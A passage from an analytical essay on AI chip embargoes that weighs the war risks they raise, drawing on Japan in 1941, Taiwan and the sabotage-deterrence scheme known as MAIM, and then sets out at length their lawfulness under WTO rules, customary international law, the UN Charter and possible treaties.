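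The case only partly fits the two-period model. Japan was a declining power even without the embargo, because the United States had begun an enormous naval building programme. Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of American strength in late 1941 to about 30% in 1944. But few of them would have put their chance of winning a long war near 0.8. If the chance was 0.4, fighting was worth 2 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the model. A settlement worth more than 0.6 would then have kept the peace, but Japan's leaders thought the American terms were worth much less.

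Washington may not have meant to cut off all oil to Japan in 1941. Irvine Anderson argued in 1975 that Roosevelt had intended to allow some sales, and that officials who controlled the frozen funds turned the freeze into a complete embargo. A modern coalition could also impose a stricter embargo than it intended if several governments and cautious companies each interpreted its rules strictly.

A chip embargo should make an attack less urgent than the oil embargo did for Japan, because oil is used up when it is burned, whereas a chip can keep working for years. In the earlier example, a target that gets no new chips still has 81% of its compute after two years. But if the target and the coalition start with equal compute and the coalition's keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the target will have only about an eighth as much as the coalition after two years. The target may worry more about that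 ratio than about how much compute it has left.

Japan also had a source of oil that its army could capture and use. No such source of advanced chips exists, which makes seizure less attractive, but the target could still try to destroy the coalition's supply.

### Taiwan

Many analysts think China is less likely to attack Taiwan because its economy needs Taiwanese chips, an idea often called the silicon shield. If a coalition cuts China off from those chips, China loses less by attacking, while its rivals still lose their main supplier. An embargo on AI chips alone would leave most of this deterrent in place, since China would still buy Taiwanese chips for phones, cars and other products, but a ban on all advanced chips would weaken it much more.

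China could stop Taiwan's chip factories without invading, by blockading the island until its small reserves of natural gas ran out. That would amount to a counter-embargo against every country that buys Taiwanese chips.

Destroying or blockading Taiwan's chip factories would not let China catch up with the United States, because American data centres would keep their existing chips. At the end of 2025 the United States had about 14 million H100-equivalents and China about two million. At Huawei's estimated output for 2026, China would need about 14 years to close that gap, even if the United States added nothing. Huawei's output will probably grow, but the calculation suggests that an attack on Taiwan would be a poor way to catch up within two years, though a better way to stop the United States from pulling further ahead.

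Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. China's decision to go to war would also depend on its view of the island as Chinese territory, the military balance and its relations with Washington, so nobody can say how much an embargo alone would add to the risk. If the United States were the target, it would be unlikely to attack Taiwan for refusing to supply chips, but it might reduce its military support, and Beijing could see that as an opportunity to take the island.

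### Deterrence by sabotage

The main alternative to an embargo in this debate is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme for deterrence by sabotage. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed. Under MAIM, however, a state would disrupt its rival's project before it succeeded rather than wait to be attacked.

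Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation. States first spy on developers, then covertly sabotage them, for example by making chips fail more often or degrading a training run. They next launch open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, followed by physical attacks. The last step is wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think a developer could not easily protect itself, since building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one.

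Their chip controls target rogue actors, not superpowers, so they hope that China will help by tracking its own chips, much as the United States wants Russia to track its nuclear material. They also write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". If so, a successful embargo on China or the United States could provoke the sabotage that states are supposed to hold in reserve under MAIM. But Hendrycks and Khoja mention the fragile supply chains for AI hardware as a weakness that powerful states could exploit for months or years. An embargo could therefore be a step on the same escalation ladder, much milder than a missile strike.

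Critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND point out that a state which gives in to it loses its AI programme, which is about all it would lose in an attack, so it may as well keep going and hope the attack fails. David Abecassis of MIRI similarly argues that sabotage would not do enough harm to deter a determined rival. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. It might also choose less risky methods if those were less likely to provoke an attack. If it ignored every warning, other states would at least know its intentions.

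Rehman and colleagues also call the threat unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression and that sabotage would be self-defence, a claim that international law may not support. Their reply about usefulness is fairly convincing, but they concede that MAIM may only delay a determined developer, a limitation that most embargoes share.

Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps, using the case of China threatening an American project. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that it will take action that delays American AI by at least six months. He then gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. Together, these give about a 25% chance that sabotage slows AI in the way Hendrycks and colleagues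 expect. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down.

An embargo might make an attack more likely by weakening one of the reasons Delaney gives against it. He suggests China might hold back because it expects to catch up quickly by copying or stealing American models. But he notes that a shortage of compute could keep it from competing even with the same models, and an embargo would make that shortage worse. He also thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if fighting over Taiwan had already begun.

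Rendall and colleagues are more sceptical that a nuclear power would attack another over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and find it hard to justify a war over an activity that looks harmless. They might still risk war if they saw clear signs of an intelligence explosion, as the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba.

Katzke and Futerman think a state that was falling behind might try a limited strike on data centres or chip factories, hoping to avoid a full nuclear response. They cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. A war game is weak evidence because its players know that nobody will die. But it is a plausible warning for a coalition whose embargo makes the target the runner-up, since a strike would probably be aimed at the coalition's data centres.

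## Whether an embargo would be lawful

An embargo that breaks a binding promise gives the target a legal ground for retaliation and reluctant coalition members an excuse to stay out. International law generally lets a state stop trading with another unless it has agreed to keep trading. Almost every possible member or target has made such an agreement by joining the World Trade Organization (WTO), so a government lawyer would start with WTO rules.

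### Export bans under trade law

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is the WTO's main treaty on goods. Article XI forbids members to restrict exports to one another except through taxes and duties, and it explicitly covers export licences. Article I requires a member to treat exports to every other member as favourably as it treats exports to any country. If the Netherlands licensed a lithography machine for South Korea and refused one for China, it would at first sight breach both articles. Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, warns that controls on AI chips could violate the norm of non-discrimination in this way.

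In *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, Jaffe (2026) finds the law less settled. The expert panels that decide trade disputes have found that a licensing system breaches Article XI if officials can refuse licences at their discretion. In a 1988 case about Japanese semiconductors, licensing delays of up to three months were enough to breach it. These rulings favour an embargoed state, since a coalition would refuse nearly all licences. But no panel has decided whether Article XI covers controls that a state adopts for security. The United States could argue that the drafters had in mind only licences used to share out quotas.

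In a 2012 ruling against China's controls on raw materials, a WTO panel accepted that a licence can be lawful if it carries out a measure that another GATT article justifies, provided officials do not have unlimited discretion. Under WTO guidance, members should report all their export restrictions and name the article that justifies each one. Jaffe infers that security controls may well breach Article XI unless the security exception covers them.

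Under WTO rules, a government has less to justify when it orders its cloud companies to refuse foreign customers than when it stops a shipment of chips, because rented compute is a service. The WTO's treaty on services mainly protects foreign suppliers who want to sell in a member's market, and has no general ban on restricting exports.

### The security exception

Under GATT Article XXI, a member may take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to trade in arms and in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military, or is taken in "time of war or other emergency in international relations". Governments disagree about how much of this each state may judge for itself.

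For decades members hardly tested the question. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that American export licences discriminated against Eastern Europe. The other members refused to examine the claim and decided on the security exception alone. Jaffe reports that Czechoslovakia lost by 17 votes to one.

*Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019) was the first panel report to interpret the exception. Ukraine had complained about Russian limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia by road and rail. Russia replied that the panel had no power to review a security measure. The panel disagreed and set out a two-part test.

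The WTO panel in Russia–Traffic in Transit held that a panel must decide objectively whether an emergency exists. An emergency could be an armed conflict, a latent one, a heightened crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political or economic disputes do not qualify. Once an emergency exists, the state has wide freedom to choose its response, but it must name its security interest in good faith, and the measure must be a plausible way to protect that interest. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 clearly counted as an emergency.

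The United States lost under a stricter version of the test in December 2022. It had defended its tariffs on steel and aluminium by arguing that a worldwide glut of the metals threatened its security. The panels found that an emergency must be at least comparable to war in the severity of its effect on international relations, and that the glut was not. Later that month another panel ruled on an American requirement that goods from Hong Kong be labelled "China". It described an emergency as a breakdown, or near-breakdown, in relations between states. It found that American concern about Hong Kong's freedoms had not led to one, since most trade and diplomacy continued.

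By this standard, a forecast that a rival is two years from a takeoff is probably not an emergency. States that still hold summits and trade heavily with each other have not reached a near-breakdown in relations. The coalition would have a better case after a military crisis over Taiwan or clear signs that a takeoff had begun. However, an embargo does the most good if it starts early, when this excuse is weakest.

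The clause on military supplies may suit an embargo better, because it requires no emergency. A coalition could argue that the most capable AI has obvious military uses, so chips for any leading developer indirectly supply the armed forces. The argument is fairly convincing for the best chips and for a developer with defence contracts. It is much weaker for a ban that also stops a retailer from buying chips to run its product recommendations.

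The coalition's reasons would also matter. The panel in the Russian case warned members against relabelling trade interests as security interests. Jaffe notes that China's complaint about American chip controls quotes the US export-control statute, which makes leadership in science and technology an aim of policy. A coalition could answer the charge of relabelling far more easily if it wanted only to prevent a dangerous takeoff, and accepted limits on its own developers, than if it wanted to keep a lead.

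The United States rejects such review altogether. It proposes that WTO members adopt an official interpretation under which each member decides for itself whether its security requires a measure, as *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) sets out. It argues that litigation is futile because no government would withdraw a security measure after losing.

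That is a realistic view of how governments behave. South Centre's *The IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026) objects that only powerful members could use this freedom. The interpretation would also protect embargoes that Washington dislikes. South Korea could cite it to justify refusing memory chips to American companies, and China to justify its controls on rare earths.

### China's complaint and the missing appeal court

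China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO on 12 December 2022, as case DS615. Inquirer's *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs* reports that the commerce ministry called the complaint necessary to defend China's legitimate interests. China invoked Articles I and XI, along with rules on services, investment and patents. It argued that the United States controls 2,800 items, compared with about 1,800 under international control regimes, and that Washington forces other countries to follow its rules.

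The United States agreed to talks but called national security issues "political matters not susceptible to review or capable of resolution by WTO dispute settlement". It let Taiwan join the talks and kept Russia out. China has since expanded its complaint, most recently in January 2025, but the case had not reached a panel when Jaffe wrote. The US Trade Representative's record, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, still lists the case as pending and has no entry after February 2023.

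China may have little to gain from going further. The United States could appeal any panel ruling to the WTO's Appellate Body, which would leave the ruling without legal force. The body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocks the appointment of judges. The United States has already appealed the rulings on metals and on Hong Kong this way. The WTO's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026) reports that it did so again at a meeting on 24 February 2026, after China won a case about American tax credits, and that 130 members failed at that meeting, for the 95th time, to start choosing new judges.

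Not every coalition member could avoid a final ruling this way. China, the EU and Japan belong to an arrangement under which members send appeals to arbitrators instead. China could therefore get a final ruling if it challenged Dutch or Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment. South Korea, Taiwan and the United States had not joined by 2025.

Even a final ruling would probably come too late to stop an embargo. The Russian case took about two years from the creation of the panel to its report, and China's case about metal tariffs took about four. WTO remedies also apply only to the future. A losing state has to withdraw the measure, and if it refuses, the winner may raise tariffs or suspend other trade obligations to a similar value. A coalition that needed an embargo for only two years could break the rules, lose, and lift the embargo before it owed anything. Breaking the rules would still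 hurt its members, because other states would have less reason to obey them when they wanted to withhold something.

### Economic pressure and non-intervention

Customary international law binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. It forbids them to coerce one another on matters that each state may decide freely, such as its economic system and foreign policy. An embargo meant to make a government give up its AI programme seems to be coercion of this kind.

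The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' main court, considered economic pressure in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had stopped aid to Nicaragua in 1981, cut its sugar quota by 90% in 1983 and imposed a full trade embargo in May 1985. The court found that arming and training rebels breached the duty of non-intervention, but that these economic measures did not. It reasoned that a state may stop trading with another unless a treaty or other specific obligation requires it to continue.

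The Nicaragua ruling is the best precedent for a coalition, but Nicaragua could still buy most goods elsewhere, whereas a compute embargo would cut off goods that nobody else makes. A court might consider that more coercive. A 1970 UN General Assembly declaration condemns economic measures that force a state to give up its sovereign rights. The declaration is not binding by itself, and Western governments have generally resisted reading it as a ban on sanctions.

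The United States nevertheless lost on the embargo, because it had a treaty of friendship and commerce with Nicaragua that required a year's notice to end. It gave notice on the day the embargo began. The treaty had a security exception for "necessary" measures, but the court decided that it could judge necessity for itself and was not persuaded that the embargo was necessary.

A coalition against the United States would face the same difficulty. The United States has similar treaties from the 1950s with Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Ending one normally takes a year's notice, which would use up half of a two-year warning. China has no such treaty with the United States, so an American embargo on China would avoid this problem.

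### Countermeasures and the missing wrong

If an embargo breaches an obligation, the coalition may try to justify it as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act by which an injured state presses another to stop breaking the law. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions for countermeasures in its *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). An unfriendly act that breaches no obligation is called retorsion and needs no such justification.

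A countermeasure requires a prior wrong by the target. It must be in proportion to the injury and should be reversible as far as possible. The injured state normally has to demand an end to the wrong, announce what it will do and offer to negotiate, though it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. It must end the measure once the target complies.

If a target has promised by treaty to admit inspectors to its data centres and then turns them away, a state to which it made that promise could lawfully suspend chip deliveries until the inspectors returned. The state could not lawfully disable the target's chips permanently, because it would be unable to undo the damage. Banning all trade over one late report would be disproportionate.

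Without such a treaty, the coalition would struggle to identify a breach of international law. No rule of general international law forbids a state from training a powerful model. In the *Nicaragua* judgment, the ICJ found that no rule limits a state's level of armaments unless the state has accepted one. By the same reasoning, a state may probably build an AI system that gives it a military advantage.

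A more promising argument concerns the risk of losing control. States have a duty to take reasonable care that activities on their territory do not seriously harm other states. The Commission's separate articles on preventing cross-border harm, also from 2001, define risk to include "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". Under these articles, a state should assess a hazardous activity, tell its neighbours about it and consult them.

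Uncontrolled superintelligence could plausibly fall under that definition, though the articles cover only harm through physical consequences, and states have not turned them into a treaty. Training a model with proper safeguards would not breach the duty, which is to assess and control the danger. Coalition members building similar systems would have to meet the same standard. The argument does not support an embargo that aims only to stop a rival from getting ahead.

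The law is also unclear about which states could respond. The 2001 articles on responsibility let any state demand that another stop breaching a duty owed to all states. They leave open whether a state that has suffered no direct injury may also take countermeasures. Western governments and Japan froze Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, although Russia had attacked Ukraine, not them. Many lawyers treat the freeze as support for countermeasures in the common interest, but the governments mostly avoided the term "countermeasures". If a danger could kill everyone, each state might instead claim to be directly affected.

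A state can plead necessity even if the target has done nothing wrong. It may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and if doing so does not seriously harm another state's essential interests. In *Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros* (1997), Hungary pleaded necessity to justify abandoning a dam project with Czechoslovakia. The ICJ accepted that even a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable, but found Hungary's fears too uncertain. If a coalition acted on a disputed forecast of AI takeoff, its defence would probably fail for the same reason.

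### Where a refusal to sell becomes force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force against another state. When governments drafted it in 1945, they rejected a Brazilian proposal to include economic pressure. Elsewhere, the Charter lists interrupting economic relations among measures that do not involve armed force, while it lists blockades among military operations. A refusal to sell chips is therefore not a use of force, however much economic harm it causes.

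A blockade differs from an embargo because it uses armed force to stop other people's trade. The General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes a blockade of another state's ports or coasts. A coalition could lawfully impose one only with a valid claim of self-defence or authorisation from the UN Security Council.

Boarding individual ships on the high seas to look for smuggled chips is less drastic, but a ship there is normally subject only to the state whose flag it flies. That state can permit a boarding. The coalition can also inspect cargo in its own ports and airports.

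During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the United States stopped ships carrying weapons to Cuba. It called the operation a "quarantine" and relied on a recommendation from the Organization of American States. The Soviet Union called it illegal, and lawyers still disagree about whether it was. It is a poor precedent for a chip embargo, because the cargo in 1962 was nuclear missiles that could reach American cities from Cuba.

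Taiwan's status makes a blockade of the island harder to classify legally. China regards Taiwan as its own territory and would probably describe a blockade as domestic law enforcement. Many lawyers argue that international law's ban on force also protects a territory that has governed itself for decades. Whatever Taiwan's status, foreign states could object to Chinese interference with their ships outside China's territorial waters.

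### Self-defence against dangerous research

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also act just before an attack. They often cite a formula from the *Caroline* affair, which followed a British raid on an American ship in 1837. Under that formula, the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

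Lawyers commonly use "pre-emptive" for force against an attack that is about to happen and "preventive" for force against a danger that may arise later, though usage varies. By that distinction, an armed strike on a developer two years from a takeoff would be preventive. An embargo at the same stage can be pre-emptive in the ordinary sense of the word, but the legal distinction does not apply to it because it involves no force.

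The middle-power agreement claims self-defence by treating the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar claim and cites Article 51 of the UN Charter. Its drafters acknowledge that they are not well versed in international law. A state that acted on this claim would have to publish its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and could not use the action to annex territory or change a government.

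Advocates of this reading could argue that the *Caroline* formula fits visible threats, such as a raiding party or an army at the border. If a superintelligence could disable every defence at once, no state would have time to respond. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed that imminence should depend partly on whether a state would have another chance to act. Advocates could argue that the last chance to act against a superintelligence comes before it exists.

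But Bethlehem was writing about expected attacks by known armed groups. Training a model is not an attack, and its developer may have no hostile plans. An accident with an uncontrolled system would be a disaster, but it would be hard to call it an armed attack by the state where it began. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel in 1981 for bombing an Iraqi reactor that Israel said would produce nuclear weapons. Most governments today would consider that reactor much closer to a weapon than a data centre is.

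A treaty could not remove these objections for states outside it, because treaties bind only the states that join them. Obligations under the UN Charter also override conflicting ones in other treaties. Even if middle powers agreed among themselves that American research was an armed attack, the United States would keep its full protection under Article 2(4).

Any state could also make this claim. China and the United States, for example, could each use it to justify striking the other's data centres. Since even a fairly good warning system may give more false alarms than true ones, a general right to strike on such warnings could be extremely dangerous. Advocates of an embargo do not need this claim and could probably recruit members more easily without it.

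### Security Council authorisation

The Security Council can remove most of these legal problems. If it finds a threat to peace, it can order all UN members to stop trading with a state, and it can authorise force if that fails. GATT's security exception covers measures that members take under the UN Charter to maintain peace, so trade law would not prohibit the embargo.

The UN Security Council can act quickly when the major powers agree. Four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Council imposed a nearly complete trade embargo, and less than three weeks later it authorised navies to enforce the embargo. It has since imposed wide trade bans on North Korea, with both China and the United States voting in favour.

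A UN Security Council decision needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States. The Council therefore cannot order an embargo on either AI superpower against its will. It could order one against a smaller state that sheltered a dangerous developer, but only if both superpowers and Russia allowed it. When the Council is deadlocked, the General Assembly can recommend an embargo. A recommendation may help politically, but it does not oblige states to join.

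The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would give no country a veto in the agency it creates. The five permanent members of the Security Council would have seats on a 15-member executive council, with one vote each. A majority could order an inspection or call for sanctions. Governments that insisted on a veto in 1945 might well refuse to join on those terms.

### Licences, foreign-made goods and contracts

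A government also needs authority under its own law. American officials have unusually broad powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which largely exempts their decisions from ordinary court review. They can require licences for particular goods, buyers or uses, and change those requirements at short notice.

The EU's main regulation on dual-use goods lets a member state control exports of unlisted items for reasons of public security. The Netherlands used national controls of this kind for ASML's machines. It could in principle use them against any destination, but a court might ask why a close ally such as the United States had become a security threat. Since 2023 the EU has also had an Anti-Coercion Instrument, which allows export restrictions in response to economic coercion. An EU embargo on the United States might therefore be easier to justify after American threats than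 before.

States disagree much more about controls on foreign-made goods. International law lets a state regulate conduct on its territory, conduct by its own nationals, and some conduct abroad that directly harms it. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over a chip that a Taiwanese company makes and sells in Asia. Aaronson describes a joint notice that three US departments issued in March 2024 to remind foreigners of their obligations under American sanctions and export controls.

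A Dutch court rejected a similar claim in 1982, during the dispute over the Soviet gas pipeline. Sensor, the Dutch subsidiary of a Texas company, had agreed to supply 2,400 strings of geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, for use in the Soviet Union. It then refused to deliver them because American rules forbade the sale. The court in The Hague found no basis in international law for applying those rules to a Dutch company and ordered Sensor to deliver. The ruling binds nobody today, and a company that followed it could still lose access to American technology.

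Some governments forbid their companies to comply with some foreign sanctions. The EU's blocking statute of 1996 applies to certain American laws on Cuba and Iran, but not to the chip controls. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets Chinese companies sue those who carry out discriminatory foreign measures against them. A supplier with factories or assets in China might therefore break Chinese law by refusing a delivery that American law forbids.

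Contracts are a smaller obstacle if the government gives a formal order. Supply contracts usually excuse a seller whose government forbids delivery, though the seller may have to return advance payments. A company that refuses to deliver only because a minister asked could owe damages. An informal request would be quicker to arrange, but companies would probably want a written order.

### What a treaty could change

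A treaty could prohibit AI development that general international law does not. If states agreed to limit training runs and admit inspectors, a breach would entitle the other parties to respond. The parties could also agree in advance which supplies to suspend, and give up the right to challenge those suspensions at the WTO.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows how a treaty can also restrict trade with outsiders. It sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists. Parties may transfer chemicals on the first list, which have almost no peaceful use, only to other parties and only for narrow purposes. Since 2000, the treaty has banned trade with non-parties in chemicals on the second list. Parties may sell chemicals on the third list, which industry uses in large quantities, to non-parties if the buyer's government certifies that the use is peaceful.

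These limits gave chemical companies a reason to want their governments to join the treaty, and American producers lobbied the Senate to ratify it. The convention now has 193 parties, and only four UN members have not joined. A compute treaty could use the same three levels, banning sales of the best AI chips to non-members and requiring certificates for ordinary ones.

The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is stricter. It would deny AI chips to non-parties and require its agency to authorise any sale of other advanced chips to them. It defines advanced chips as those made on a 28-nanometre process or better, which would include many chips for phones and cars. Controls this broad would be harder to defend as a security measure.

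The convention restricts what its parties may sell, but it does not take away a non-party's rights under other treaties. Jaffe points out that even when another treaty requires a restriction, the WTO expects members to justify it under a WTO rule. No non-party has challenged the chemical limits at the WTO, perhaps because few governments want to defend a right to buy ingredients for nerve gas. China or the United States would be much more willing to bring a case over chips.

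WTO members could make an embargo lawful under WTO rules by granting a waiver, as they did in 2003 for trade limits meant to keep diamonds from funding wars. A waiver formally needs the approval of three-quarters of members, but in practice the WTO decides by consensus, so a superpower could probably block one aimed at itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention's trade restrictions were acceptable because the treaty bans the weapons for all its parties. A coalition that copied those restrictions while still building the systems it denied to others would lack that justification.

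### The measures compared

The table assumes that the Security Council has not acted and that the target has joined no AI treaty.

| Measure | Best argument that it is lawful | Best argument that it is unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing new licences for AI chips | The chips indirectly supply a military, so GATT's security exception applies | Article XI forbids discretionary export licensing, and most buyers are civilian |
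| Cutting off rented compute | The WTO's services treaty has no general ban on export restrictions | Another trade treaty may promise access; the cut may breach contracts |
| Revoking licences and ending service for machines already sold | The state may withdraw permission when its security requires it | The buyer relied on the licence; a friendship treaty may require notice |
| Controlling foreign-made goods | The goods exist only because of the controlling state's technology | A state cannot regulate foreigners abroad merely because they use its technology |
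| Stopping all trade with the target | *Nicaragua*: a state need not continue trading unless it has agreed to | Nearly all states have agreed to, and a total ban goes far beyond AI |
| Freezing the target's state assets | It is a reversible countermeasure against a danger to all states | The target has committed no clear wrong, and its central bank has immunity |
| Boarding ships to seize smuggled chips | The ship's flag state consents | Without consent, no general rule allows a search for chips on the high seas |
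| Sabotaging or bombing data centres | Self-defence must be possible before the last chance to act has passed | Training a model is not an armed attack |
| Blockading the target's ports | Same as for sabotage, if narrower measures have failed | The 1974 definition lists it as aggression, and it harms civilians and neutral states |
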